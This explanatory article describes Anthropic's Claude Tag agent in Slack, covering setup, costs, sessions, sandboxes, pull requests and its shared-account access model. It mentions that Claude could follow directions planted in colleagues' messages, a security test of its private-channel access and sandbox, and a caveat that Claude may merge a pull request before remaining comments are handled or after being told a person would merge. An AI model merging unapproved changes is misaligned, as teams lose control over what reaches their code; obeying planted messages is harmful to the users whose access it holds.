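# Claude Tag: Anthropic's AI teammate in Slack, from its June 2026 launch to December 2026

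## Slack, AI agents and Claude's earlier Slack app

Claude Tag is an AI agent that works inside Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, released it in beta on 23 June 2026 for customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. When someone types @Claude with a request in a Slack channel, the agent does the work using the tools the customer has given it and posts the result for everyone in the channel to read. If the customer allows it, Claude Tag also posts updates and follows up on unfinished work without being asked. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, compares using it to working with a teammate.

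Anthropic released its first Claude app for Slack in 2023 and a much more capable one in 2025, which Claude Tag replaced. Most of what is new about Claude Tag is easiest to see by comparing it with the 2025 app, which is hard to understand without some knowledge of Slack.

### How Slack is organised

A company's space in Slack is called a workspace. It consists of channels, which are shared rooms that people set up for a team, project or topic. Large companies often run several workspaces, and a person who belongs to more than one has a separate account in each, according to Slack's help centre.

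Any member of the workspace can browse and join a public channel, and can search everything in it without joining. Guests, who have restricted accounts, cannot browse channels this way. People can join a private channel only if an existing member adds them. Stanford University IT tells the university's Slack users that nobody outside a private channel can search its contents, not even workspace administrators. Slack encourages companies to keep most channels public.

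People can reply to a single message in a channel, and the replies form a thread alongside the main conversation. Direct messages are outside channels, between two people or in a small group. Companies also add apps, which are programs from Slack or other software makers. An app such as Claude has a name and picture like any member, and people call on it by typing @ and its name.

Salesforce, a business software company, bought Slack in 2021 for $27.7 billion, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic drops Claude Tag into Slack, replacing its Claude app*. Salesforce is Anthropic's partner and owns the platform Claude Tag runs on, but it also competes with Anthropic by selling its own AI agents.

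### Why the record of conversations matters

A language model can draw only on its training data and the material it is given. Neither normally includes why a company dropped a supplier or who promised to fix the billing page, and in many companies the only written record of such things is in chat. Salesforce's training page *Compare Channel Types in Slack* recommends working in channels because the team leaves a record of decisions and context that AI can later find and share. Josh Ma, an engineering lead at the coding-tool company Cursor, said in an announcement by Slack (2026) that Slack holds design decisions, discussions of incidents and the reasons for trade-offs, and that an agent can use all of it when it writes a new feature.

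These people all sell something that depends on the claim. It is still plausible, since a new employee reads back through a channel for the same reason. Slack's conduct also suggests that it considers the data valuable. The Letter Two's *Slack Opens Up Conversational Data to Power Smarter AI Agents* (2025) reports that users objected in 2024 when they learned that Slack was using their data to train the models behind its search results and its channel and emoji recommendations. It also reports that in 2025 Slack changed its terms to forbid outside developers from copying or permanently storing messages in bulk, then on 1 October opened the conversations to AI agents through a route that it controls.

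That route has two parts. One is a search interface that lets an outside program retrieve only the relevant messages and files, within existing access permissions and without downloading the archive. The other is a server through which AI models can read Slack and act in it, for instance by sending a message. Salesforce announced both in *Slack Expands Platform to Power Secure, Context-Aware AI Apps and Agents*. In that announcement, Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for Claude, said that such institutional knowledge had until then been out of reach for assistants like Claude. Both became generally available on 17 February 2026. Slack reported that use had grown 25-fold since October, though from the small base of a limited release.

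### Agents, connectors and accounts

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, deciding what to do next as it goes. If someone asks why sign-ups fell last week, a chatbot with no tools can suggest some likely reasons, but an agent can query the company's database, find that the drop began on Tuesday, look up what the engineers changed that day and post a chart.

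It needs access to the company's systems to do that. A connector links an AI model to one outside tool, such as a calendar, a document store or Slack itself. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published for connecting AI applications to tools. A tool's maker runs one MCP server, and any AI product that supports the standard can then use the tool. Without a standard, each pairing of AI product and tool needs its own custom link.

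A connector also needs an account to log in with. Most often it uses a person's own account, so the AI can see what that person can see, and the tool's records show that person's name. The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. An administrator creates it and decides what it may do, and the records show its actions under its own name.

In programming, a repository is where a team keeps its code and the history of every change, often on the hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. Pull requests suit agents well because an agent can finish a piece of work and leave a person to decide whether to accept it.

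Anthropic already had two agents that worked in this way for individuals. Claude Code, its coding agent, runs in a programmer's terminal (a window for typed commands), in a code editor or on the web. It reads a whole project, edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. The software developer Simon Willison has long argued that it is a general agent disguised as a tool for developers, because running code can accomplish almost any computer task. He repeated the point in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026), published on 12 January, the day Anthropic released Cowork.

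Cowork applies the same idea to office work. The user sets a goal and picks the files and tools, and Claude makes a plan and carries it out. Anthropic told Axios that Cowork uses the same architecture as Claude Code (*Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, 2026).

Claude Code and Cowork each serve one person. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, Claude Code uses that person's own credentials and files, Cowork uses their own connectors, and only they see the work.

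### Claude in Slack from 2023 to early 2026

The first Claude app for Slack appeared in beta in March 2023, according to Plushcap's *March 2023 Summaries* (2023), a digest of company blogs. People tagged @Claude in a channel, and it answered in a thread that everyone there could see. It could summarise the thread, help with writing and answer questions, but each follow-up required another tag. Although the app was a chatbot, Slack's listing compared it to an engaged employee, so Claude was being described in the language of teammates long before Claude Tag.

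On 1 October 2025, the day Slack opened its data to agents, Anthropic announced an integration between Claude and Slack. Anthropic's *Claude and Slack* (2025) describes two ways to use it. People could use Claude inside Slack in a direct message, in a side panel, or by mentioning @Claude in a thread. They could also use a Slack connector in the Claude app, which let Claude search their channels, direct messages and shared files, for example to prepare for a meeting.

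Once an administrator had approved Claude's earlier Slack app, each person logged in with their own Claude account. Claude could search only the channels open to that person, and it could draw on documents and email the person had already connected. When someone mentioned @Claude in a public thread, it wrote a private draft that the person could edit or discard before anyone else saw it.

Claude Code came to Slack on 8 December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack* (2025). This was the first version that could carry out a task assigned in a channel. When someone tagged Claude, for example under a bug report, it judged whether the message was a coding task. If so, it gathered the surrounding messages, chose one of the person's connected repositories, and started a Claude Code session on the web. It posted progress in the thread and finished with two links, one to the full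 session and one for opening a pull request.

According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Code in Slack*, each session was also tied to the person asking. It ran under that person's Claude account and counted against their plan's usage limits. A colleague without access to Claude Code on the web got an ordinary chat reply to the same request.

A third step followed on 26 January 2026, when Anthropic brought working versions of Slack, Asana, Figma and several other companies' tools into the Claude app (*Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude*, 2026). Users could search Slack from a Claude conversation, draft a message, preview its formatting and send it. On the same day, Anthropic extended the Slack connector to subscribers on its individual Pro and Max plans. The connector brought Slack into one person's Claude window, roughly the reverse of what Claude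 Tag would do five months later.

### What the earlier app could not do

*Migrate from the earlier Claude in Slack*, Anthropic's guide for administrators, compares Claude Tag with the earlier app. It lists "None" for the earlier app under both "memory" and "standing work", which means scheduled jobs and monitoring a channel. Each request to the earlier app started a new session. Each user had to set up the app individually, and Claude answered as that user, with that user's connectors.

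The help pages for the earlier app support the comparison, although Anthropic had some reason to make a product it was about to retire look limited. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Slack*, Claude took part in a channel conversation only when someone mentioned it. It then received the last 20 messages of the channel, or the last 50 if the mention came in a thread, so somebody had to explain again anything the team had settled before that. The description "no memory" is accurate only for channels, because a direct message with Claude kept its full history.

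Suppose that Ana, an engineer, tags Claude to fix a fault on the payments page. Claude starts a session under Ana's account, works in a repository that Ana has connected, and opens a pull request in Ana's name. Ben, a teammate, later sees in the thread that the fix has broken something else and tags Claude to correct it. His request starts a new session under his own account, with his own repositories. If Ben has never connected the payments repository, Claude cannot make the correction, even though it worked in that repository for Ana earlier in the same thread.

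Using one person's access in a shared channel also carried risks. If Ana had connected her email and private documents, Claude could read them, and its answers went to a channel whose other members had no access to that material. The private drafts of October 2025 were a safeguard against this. By May 2026 the help page no longer mentioned them. Claude replied directly in the thread, and users could delete a message afterwards if it contained something they had not meant to share. A colleague's message could also steer Claude while it was acting with Ana's credentials. The Claude Code documentation warned that Claude might follow directions in other people's messages when it read a conversation for context, and advised using it only in conversations the user trusted.

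A private assistant doesn't have these problems, because it has one user and can use that user's access. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* calls this arrangement "single player" and a shared channel "multiplayer". In a channel of forty people, members have different permissions, and different Claude accounts or none, so there is no obvious choice of whose access Claude should use. Work that one person starts also has to be accessible to others. Anthropic therefore stopped using members' accounts in channels and gave Claude its own service accounts.

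## What Anthropic launched on 23 June 2026 and how a company sets it up

Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans could use Claude Tag from the day it was announced. Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag* says it was not available on the individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) or to companies that run Claude through another provider's service. A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026), described the launch as a further push into the business market, where AI start-ups compete hardest.

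Press accounts differed on how finished the product was. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* (Constantin, 2026) called it a research preview, which usually means an early, experimental release. Anthropic called it a beta, and in December still described it as a public beta whose features might change before general release.

At launch, Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. By October, administrators could choose a different model for all of Slack, for one workspace or for one channel.

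### The four properties

Anthropic presented Claude Tag as the start of an evolution of Claude Code, and said an internal version produced 65% of its product team's code. It named four advantages of Claude Tag over its existing products.

Claude Tag is "multiplayer", which means everyone in a channel works with the same Claude and can continue from where the last person stopped. Ben could ask for a correction in the thread where Ana had asked for the original fix, as long as an administrator had given Claude access to the payments repository.

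Claude also learns over time by following the channel and remembering relevant information, so people have to explain less with each request. With permission, it can learn from other channels and data sources too.

Anthropic's third claim was that Claude takes initiative. Its unprompted updates and follow-ups depend on a setting for "ambient" behaviour.

Finally, Claude works asynchronously, so people can hand over a task and do something else. This was the least new of the four, because Claude Code had been running tasks from Slack in the background since December 2025. Claude Tag can also schedule tasks for itself and pursue a project for hours or days.

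Direct messages remained private and closer to the old arrangement. In them, Claude uses the tools the person has connected to their own Claude account.

### Setting it up

According to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, only an Owner or Primary Owner of the company's Claude organisation can turn Claude Tag on; the lower Admin role is not enough. Setup also requires administrator rights in Slack, which often belong to a different person. Other staff don't need to install anything.

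According to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Tag*, organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement cannot use Claude Tag because it stores session transcripts and channel memory. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys or use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law also cannot use it.

**Pairing the workspace.** The Slack administrator installs the Claude app, invites Claude to a channel and posts "@Claude connect" with no other text. Claude replies with a code that only the administrator can see. The Owner pastes the code into the setup page on Claude's website, which links the Slack workspace to the Claude organisation that will pay for its use. The code works once and expires after 15 minutes, so Anthropic advises the two people to be online at the same time. Companies on Enterprise Grid, Slack's product for running many workspaces, can choose a code for the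 single workspace or one for the whole company.

**Connecting tools.** Claude Tag starts with no access of its own to anything outside Slack. To give it access to code, an owner of the company's GitHub organisation installs the Claude GitHub App, and an administrator then chooses which repositories Claude may use.

Most other tools take more work. The administrator creates an email address for Claude and invites it to the tool as a member. They then sign in as Claude, create an API key (a credential that lets a program log in) and paste it into Claude Tag's settings. If the tool offers service accounts, the administrator creates one instead. Anthropic recommends giving Claude the narrowest role that covers the work, and read-only access where possible.

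By default, the first credential an administrator adds for a service through the general connectors page takes effect in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it. An administrator who wants only the finance channel to have access to the accounting system has to limit the connection to that channel before saving it.

Connecting tools was the second of four steps in Anthropic's original setup instructions. By October Anthropic had moved most of that step to after a company's own launch, so that the company could try Claude on Slack conversations alone. AI Radar's *Claude Tag is now available in beta via Claude Enterprise* (2026), an automated digest of announcements by Amazon's cloud business AWS, put the administrator's setup time at about an hour. That is plausible for a company with one or two tools but too low for one that restricts network traffic by address, since Anthropic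 warns that changes to those restrictions take days to approve in many organisations.

**Setting a monthly limit and launching.** The Owner sets a monthly spending limit for Claude Tag. In the October version of setup, they also pick at least one public channel for Claude to join, then press the launch button. Claude sends every workspace member a direct message to help them get started, unless the Owner turns this off. By default, anyone in the workspace can then tag Claude in a channel it has joined, even without a Claude account. To run a small trial, the Owner has to restrict access and turn off the messages before launching.

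At launch, Anthropic told administrators to test Claude in a private channel. Its later guide suggests testing in one of the channels chosen during setup and gives some requests to try. The first asks Claude to summarise the decisions made in the channel that week and list the open questions. The test succeeds if Claude replies in a thread with a footer naming the model.

In the next test, the administrator asks Claude what it can access from the channel, then requests something small from one of the tools, such as the five newest issues in a bug tracker. The administrator should also check that the request appears in the tool's own log under Claude's account. If Claude cannot find a newly connected tool, the administrator should start a new thread, because Claude does not detect new connections in an existing one.

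### What it costs

Anthropic charges no extra fee per person for adding Claude to Slack. It meters Claude's work in channels and bills the organisation for it. A direct message normally counts against the sender's own Claude account, but by October a direct message from someone who had not connected an account could be charged to the organisation.

According to Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*, a company pays nothing when Claude reads messages in a channel, decides whether to reply or gives a short answer from what it already knows. Charges begin when Claude starts a working session, even if nobody asked it to.

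Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Input is what the model reads, including material it rereads at later steps of a task, and output is what it writes. These are the standard rates for software developers. Enterprise customers pay the same rates for usage, plus a fixed fee for each seat, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. Anthropic charges usage on the same basis against the credits that Team customers buy in advance, according to its *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*.

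Anthropic publishes no estimate of what a typical task costs, so any monthly figure depends on a guess about its size. Suppose that a support team gives Claude 20 tasks each working day, and that the average task uses 300,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The cost of one task is then:

- input: 0.3 million × $5 = $1.50
- output: 0.02 million × $25 = $0.50
- total: $2.00

In a month with 21 working days, the team's 420 tasks would cost $840. If the average task were five times as large, they would cost $4,200. Neither figure includes discounts or the 10% surcharge for Enterprise customers who require Anthropic to run the model only in the United States.

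Team organisations have to buy credits before Claude will work in channels. Enterprise customers who signed up online also pay in advance, while those who bought through Anthropic's sales staff get a monthly invoice. An invoiced customer's bill has no upper limit until an Owner sets one.

### Spending limits

An Owner can set one limit for the whole organisation and others for individual channels. The preset choices at launch included $100, $250, $500 and $1,000 a month, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Launches Claude Tag, Bringing an AI Teammate Directly Into Slack*. By October they ran from $500 to $5,000, with $2,500 already selected for a company that had no limit yet. An Owner could also enter another amount or choose no limit. The increase may reflect what early customers were spending, but it also encourages new ones to allow more. The support team in the example, spending $840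 a month, would stay well under a $2,500 limit. With the larger tasks, the team would reach that limit after about three-fifths of the month's work.

When spending reaches a limit, Claude stops and tells the person in the thread that it could not finish. At launch Anthropic notified administrators at 75% and 95% of a limit. By December Claude posted warnings at 75% and 90% in the channel where it was working when spending crossed the threshold, so everyone there could see them. The limit counts usage at list price, so a company with a negotiated discount reaches its limit before its bill reaches that amount.

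Administrators can see spending by channel, and Anthropic suggests giving each team its own channels so that the channel limits work as team budgets. They can also see roughly how much is spent on requests from people, scheduled jobs and work that Claude started by itself. Enterprise customers can break the cost down further by Slack user through Anthropic's reporting API. The API assigns the cost of each reply to the person whose message Claude was answering, so the cost of one thread may be divided among several people, although the organisation still pays the bill.

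### Launch credits and sales through AWS

Anthropic gave eligible customers a one-time credit to encourage whole companies to try Claude Tag. Anthropic's *Claude Tag launch promo for Claude Team and Enterprise* confirms the amounts the press reported: $25,000 for each Enterprise organisation and $2,500 for each Team organisation with at least ten paid seats. Enterprise customers on a free trial did not qualify. Each organisation received one shared credit, which Anthropic applied automatically. The credit covered work in channels but not direct messages or other Claude products.

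All unused credits expired on 1 September 2026, ten weeks after the launch. The support team in the example would have spent about $2,000 in that time, so a Team credit would have covered all of it.

A credit can also hide the cost of a company's usage. While a credit covers the work, the usage page shows $0.00 for each channel, and the administrator has to check a separate analytics page for the list price. A company that watched only the usage page could have come to use Claude Tag regularly over the summer without learning what it cost until September.

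AWS announced on the same day that companies buying Claude Enterprise through its marketplace could use Claude Tag. AI Radar reports that they got the same features and controls as Anthropic's direct customers, and that their usage counted towards any minimum spending they had promised AWS. This can help a large company, because it can pay for Claude Tag from a budget it has already committed. Marketplace buyers pay AWS each month for what they have used, and they also qualified for the launch credit. Companies that were not AWS customers could get Claude Tag too, although AI Radar reports otherwise.

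### Moving from the earlier app

Customers could not keep the earlier Slack app for long. Anthropic's announcement gave administrators 30 days to opt in, and its help page listed 3 August 2026 as the date the old app would switch over. *Claude Tag Lands in Slack* (Law, 2026) reported the two together, as if the 30 days led up to the retirement, but 30 days from the launch ended on 23 July. In July Anthropic was still telling administrators to ask their account team for the switchover date.

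The old and new versions used the same Slack app and @Claude name, so nobody had to uninstall anything. Once an administrator paired the workspace, its channels used the new version by default. During July, an administrator could keep chosen channels on the old version while preparing Claude's access to tools.

That preparation mattered because the repositories and tools that individual members had connected did not carry over to Claude in channels. Slack settings such as the list of allowed users did carry over, and people kept the link to their own Claude account for direct messages. But Claude could not work on a team's code in channels until an administrator connected GitHub, so a team used to asking for code fixes would find Claude less useful for a while if the workspace was paired before the tools were set up.

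Programmers could tell from a pull request which version was answering, because Claude Tag opens it as the Claude GitHub App, not in the name of the person who asked.

Companies had to set up Claude Tag before it would work. According to Anthropic, by December people in a workspace that no organisation had paired got only a reply saying Claude Tag was not set up. In a paired workspace, people using a channel still on the old version got a notice or no answer until an administrator changed the setting.

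## How Claude Tag carries out a request

Anthropic explains Claude Tag in its documentation with an invented conversation in a channel called #launch-week. At 9:02 Jordan tags Claude, asks how the launch preparations are going and tells it to collect whatever is still open in the channel. Claude replies within a minute that it will go through the open threads and the launch plan. It adds a checklist and ticks off the items as it reads 14 threads, compares them with the plan in Google Drive, works out who each task is waiting on and drafts a summary. At 9:06 Sam, a colleague, asks for the vendor quotes from last week's thread to be included. Two minutes later Claude reports that eight items are closed and three are open. The oldest open item is a venue contract that has been with the legal department since the 2nd.

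The six minutes are illustrative and do not measure Claude's speed, but the sequence is real. The Rundown AI's *Delegate Team Tasks to Claude Inside Slack* describes a test in which Claude picked up a request, showed a checklist, opened a cloud session, worked through files in Google Drive and reported back in Slack.

### Starting a task and following its progress

The request must be in the same message as the tag, and the message must be new. Claude does not start work when someone edits an old message to add @Claude. At launch, a tag with a task started a session in the thread under that message. By October, a tag outside any thread went first to a session for the whole channel. That session can answer a quick question itself and starts a separate session in a thread for anything that needs investigation, tools or a longer exchange.

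A working indicator at the bottom of the thread shows that Claude has picked up the task. Originally, users couldn't tell whether Claude had noticed them during what Anthropic called "the silent first minute" in *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026). In that post, dated 13 August, Anthropic said Claude now acknowledged requests within seconds. Anthropic still warned in its beginner's guide in November that the first reply to a long task could take a minute or more, so the indicator is the better sign that Claude has started.

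Claude updates the checklist by editing its first message, and Slack doesn't send notifications for edits. Between 9:02 and 9:06, nobody in #launch-week would have received an alert, although Claude was reading throughout. People have to check progress themselves, by opening the thread or asking Claude how it is getting on. They can also send "@Claude !status" to get a private note saying whether it is still working.

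In July Anthropic told users that Claude would tell them in a reply if it got stuck. By October the documentation said only that Claude "usually" reports a problem. If a thread stays silent for much longer than the task should take, its session may be stuck, and "@Claude !restart" replaces it with a new one. According to Anthropic's list of commands, the new session rereads the thread but keeps nothing else from the old one. Any unfinished work is lost, so restarting is a last resort.

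Anthropic's *Claude Tag for Claude Code users* says that a permission checker reviews each action and can stop it. Claude does not ask for approval before each step, unlike Claude Code, which can when someone runs it on their own machine. Administrators can approve routine actions in advance.

### How colleagues redirect the work

Sam did not tag Claude or start again. Once Claude is working in a thread, it reads every reply there, and anyone in the channel can add information, change the approach or take over the task. Claude sometimes answers a message meant for somebody else, but people can tell it to respond in that thread only when tagged.

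By October the working indicator in channels also had a Stop button. Pressing it interrupts Claude without ending the session, and Claude posts a line naming the person who pressed it. Someone then has to tag Claude to resume the work or give it a new instruction.

Anthropic recommends correcting Claude in a new reply, which is more reliable than changing an earlier message. Suppose Sam replies in a thread to ask for last month's vendor quotes, then edits the reply to say last week's. In July, the edit would not have changed what Claude had already received. Under the October rules, Claude gets a note with both versions but may not act on the change. If Sam deletes the reply instead, Claude isn't notified and keeps what it has read. Deleting the first message of the thread closes the session.

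It also helps to say at the start what would count as finished. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* contrasts "look at this", which invites an open-ended report, with a request to post the project status and tag the requester, which Claude can tell it has completed. Claude can finish a coding task by itself if the goal is for the automated tests to pass and it can see the results. When a memo needs a person's approval, the thread stays open until somebody reads it. Claude can run as many threads as people start, so in a busy channel the limit is likely to be how much time people have to review its work.

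### The computer behind a session

Claude does this work in a sandbox, a temporary computer separate from the users' own machines. The sandbox runs the same engine as Claude Code on the web, so Claude can write and run programs as well as compose messages. Even if the company hasn't connected any outside tools, Claude can take a data file someone posts in Slack, write a short program to analyse it and return a chart.

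The fullest outside description is *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, an engineer's account from about a week after the launch. The engineer asked Claude what it was running on, then had it run commands to check the answers. Each session had its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger one. The virtual machine ran Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, with four virtual processors and 15 GiB of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop. Claude used the root account, which has full control of the machine.

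The engineer reported the root access and other findings to Anthropic as a possible security flaw. Anthropic closed the report and said the system was working as designed. In its view, users may do anything with the virtual machine during a session, and the protection that matters is the machine's separation from the computer hosting it and from other customers' sessions. The engineer accepted the technical argument but objected that someone in finance or human resources who tags a friendly assistant does not know they are operating a Linux machine.

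That is a fair complaint about how Anthropic presents the product. But root access on a disposable computer is less alarming than it sounds, because a coding agent often has to install software. The engineer also found that Claude's own program files were on read-only disks, which protects them if a command damages the rest of the system.

Claude's main agent followed the Slack conversation but could not run commands or open files. It passed each such job to a worker agent, which started without the conversation history, did the job, returned the result and ended. Claude's writing appeared in Slack only if it used a specific tool to post it. Claude could therefore write a complete answer that nobody in the channel saw, so a script checked at the end of each turn whether it had posted something or recorded that no reply was needed. If it had done neither, the script prompted it again, up to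 three times.

These observations come from one company's workspace in the product's first weeks, and Anthropic may have changed the details since. According to later documentation, an organisation can also run sessions on its own infrastructure.

### What remains when a thread goes quiet

Anthropic shuts down the sandbox a few minutes after Claude finishes its turn. The session remains, and Claude resumes it in a new sandbox when someone next replies in the thread. This can repeat for as long as people use the thread.

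Claude still has the conversation, because Anthropic keeps a transcript separately from Slack. It also has its notes about the channel. The engineer found that these were copied to a separate service and restored to each new machine. Anything Claude has posted in Slack or sent to another system, such as code pushed to GitHub, stays there. Files that existed only in the old sandbox are gone.

Suppose Claude built a spreadsheet of the open launch items one morning while working for Jordan, but posted only the summary. If Jordan asks for the spreadsheet that afternoon, Claude knows what it did but no longer has the file. It can make another, but the new one may differ if people have closed some items since then.

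The same loss can happen mid-task if the machine stops unexpectedly. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, Claude then repeats the interrupted step, and users should check for missing files and drafts. For long jobs, Anthropic advises telling Claude to post drafts and push code as it goes.

A thread can also become too long for a session to handle. Retrying in the same thread will not help, so someone has to start a new thread, preferably with a summary of the old one.

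### Why two threads don't share their work

Each thread has its own session and sandbox, even within the same channel. If Ben asks about the launch in a new thread, Claude can read the summary it posted for Jordan but cannot open a working file from Jordan's session. This separation is useful when people run several tasks at once, because Claude can change copies of the same code in two threads without one task overwriting the other's files.

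The channel-wide session makes the separation less strict than it was at launch, because it reads messages posted outside threads and can pass a new message to work already under way. Claude replaces this session after about an hour without activity in the channel or its threads, or when the session is about a day old and the channel is quiet. The new session doesn't carry over what the old one was working on, but the channel's history and Claude's saved notes are unaffected.

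When a discussion outgrows its thread, someone can use the "!fork" command to continue it in a new one. Claude starts the new thread with the old conversation as background and links the two. The command works only from public channels, because a fork could otherwise show a private discussion to a different audience.

In July, a thread also kept the tools it started with. Claude loaded the channel's connections, skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) and plugins when the session began, and any changes an administrator made later did not apply to that thread. Anthropic stressed that waiting would not help.

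By October, Anthropic had relaxed the rule for connectors, which the system now checks each time Claude makes a request. If an administrator connects the company's bug tracker while a thread is running, Claude can use it there, but Claude isn't notified, so someone has to ask for the tracker by name. Skills, plugins and the administrator's instructions still stay as they were when the session started. A thread several weeks old can therefore keep failing at something that works in a new one, until someone restarts its session.

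### What Claude reads

Claude can read its own thread and the history of the channel, including pinned items. It can also search the workspace's public channels by keyword, even those it has not joined. It can read a public channel in full only if it is a member.

For a request like Jordan's, a search for "launch" could miss a message in a design channel that Claude has not joined if the message says only "still waiting for the final logo". Anthropic's troubleshooting guide says that the most common wrong answer in Slack is an incomplete one, where Claude checks one source or one range of dates and presents the result as complete. It suggests asking which channels Claude searched, or asking to see the query it ran.

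Claude can read a private channel only when someone asks from inside it. When Pluto Security tested this in a live workspace, Claude refused to summarise a private channel for a member of that channel who asked from elsewhere, even when the testers supplied the channel's internal ID. Claude read the channel normally when the request came from inside it.

Claude accepts up to five files per message and ignores any beyond the fifth. In November the size limits were about 3.75 MB for an image, 5 MB for a PDF and 100 MB for other files. If an image or PDF is too large, Claude answers from the rest of the message.

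**Joining a long thread late.** If someone tags Claude at the start of a thread, it reads the replies as they arrive. If they first tag it partway through, it receives only some of the earlier messages. According to the July 2026 documentation, Claude received up to 50 messages, counted from the start of the thread, and no replies from other bots.

Take a thread in which people have written 80 messages before anyone tags Claude. Under the July rule:

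- Claude receives messages 1 to 50.
- It does not receive messages 51 to 80.
- It therefore misses the latest 30, or 37.5% of the discussion.

The earlier Slack app had the same limit but took the most recent messages, so it would have received messages 31 to 80. For many requests that was the better choice, because a team tends to settle a question towards the end of a thread. Someone who tagged Claude Tag after message 80 and asked it to write up the decision could have got a record of a proposal the team had since rejected.

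The newest documentation does not repeat the figure of 50. The October version says that Claude gets "a window of the thread's messages, not the whole thread", but does not specify the window's size or which end of the thread it comes from. November's beginner's guide mentions the first message and "earlier replies". Some limit therefore remains, but the figure is reliable only for July. Anthropic still advises users to repeat anything important in the message that tags Claude.

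Excluding other bots' replies can matter as much as the number. For example, in a thread about a failing website, a monitoring program may have posted the error details that the engineers are discussing. Someone who brings Claude into that thread late should paste those details into the request.

### What Claude hands back

Claude chooses a form that suits the task. A short question gets an ordinary Slack reply, while a request for data may produce a chart or a file attached to the thread. Claude can update a regular digest or an index by editing it in place. Anthropic's *Turn threads into docs and tickets* suggests asking for a one-page record of a decision, a reply to a customer in under 150 words, or a ticket in the company's issue tracker. It also advises naming the format and length, because a request for "a doc" leaves Claude to guess.

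Anthropic describes one such case from its own marketing team. In a thread of more than 15 messages, several people had made suggestions, with some disagreement about what sales staff needed. Hema Thanki tagged Claude in the thread and had a document ready for review in 45 minutes.

For a dashboard or status page, Claude can publish a web page on claude.ai and post the link. The page stays up after the session ends. Anyone with access to the channel can open it, and people can ask for changes in the original thread.

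Claude can also post a result in another public channel of the same workspace if it is a member there. It adds a line that identifies where the request came from and, if someone asked in a thread, who last addressed Claude. Replies under that message do not reach the original session, so anyone who wants to change the work has to go back to the thread where it began.

At launch, each result ended with a link to a read-only record of the session, including every tool use. This record is the best way to check how Claude reached an answer. According to the November troubleshooting guide, any member of the workspace can open the record of a session in a public channel, but only channel members and the person who started the session can open one from a private channel. Opening a record also requires an account in the company's Claude organisation, although tagging Claude does not.

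### How a coding task ends in a pull request

In a second example from Anthropic's overview of the product, Dana says in a channel that the checkout page has been slow all morning. Leo agrees and asks Claude to compare the page's speed before and after that morning's release. Claude gets the response times from Datadog, a monitoring service, and examines what the release changed. It reproduces the slow database query and begins opening a pull request with a fix.

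A new session starts without any code, so Anthropic tells engineers to name the repository in their first message. If they don't name one, Claude picks from those the channel can use, and sometimes picks the wrong one. Claude copies the repository, with its full history, into the sandbox if an administrator has allowed the channel to use it. After copying the repository, Claude loads the project's CLAUDE.md file, where the team lists its conventions and any software Claude needs to install.

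Claude edits the copy, sends the changes to GitHub and usually opens a draft pull request, with a link in the Slack thread. It can then follow the pull request, report whether the automated tests passed, fix failures and respond to reviewers' comments until the change is ready to merge.

Anthropic intends people to approve and merge pull requests, but an instruction in Slack does not guarantee this. If asked to look after a pull request "until it merges", Claude may merge it as soon as the approvals arrive, before anyone has dealt with the remaining comments. During a long task, Claude can lose track of even a clear statement that a person will do the merging. To prevent Claude from merging, a company has to use GitHub's settings to restrict who can merge.

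Because Claude Tag opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, the person who asked for a change can approve and merge it alone, according to Anthropic's GitHub guide. With the earlier Slack app, a fix that Ana requested counted as her own pull request. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so a colleague had to review the fix if the branch required one approval. To keep a second reviewer with Claude Tag, the company can require two approvals for every pull request on the branch, including those that people write themselves, or build an automatic check that applies only to Claude's.

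## Whose access Claude uses and what it remembers in each channel

Claude has its own accounts in channels, an arrangement Anthropic calls agent identity. Administrators decide what Claude can reach in each channel, and everyone there gets the same access through it, whatever their own permissions are. By December Anthropic had added one exception, which lets Claude use a member's personal connectors for that member's own tasks once the member allows it.

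### Why Anthropic gave Claude its own accounts

Noah Zweben, who works on Claude Code, gives two reasons in an Anthropic post why a shared agent can't use one person's access.

One reason not to run an agent on a user's account is that agents now keep working after the user has logged off. They schedule their own work and respond to events, and Anthropic says the length of task they can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Suppose Ana asks Claude to check the error logs every Monday and propose fixes. If Claude used her account, it would act in her name while she was on holiday, and the job would break when she left the company.

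The other reason is that several people direct the work at once, so no one person's permissions are right every time. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees and adds that if access depended on who was present, it would change whenever somebody joined or left. Curity sells access-control software and criticises much of the rest of the design, so its agreement is some evidence that this point is right.

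Separate accounts also let an administrator end Claude's access everywhere by revoking one identity. Anthropic says that because Claude holds nobody's personal credentials, people can never use a shared channel to get into someone else's private documents.

That last claim depends on how a company sets Claude up. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), which the security company wrote after discussing the model with Anthropic, reports that connectors such as Google Drive reuse the sign-in of the administrator who connected them. If an Owner connects Drive while signed in as themselves, people in the channel may be able to reach the Owner's documents through Claude. Signing in with a separate email address created for Claude, as Anthropic advises, guards against this.

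### A member can reach things through Claude that they can't reach alone

If an administrator has given a channel access to a repository, any member of the channel can ask Claude to read the repository, including members with no access of their own. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that work autonomously for a whole team.

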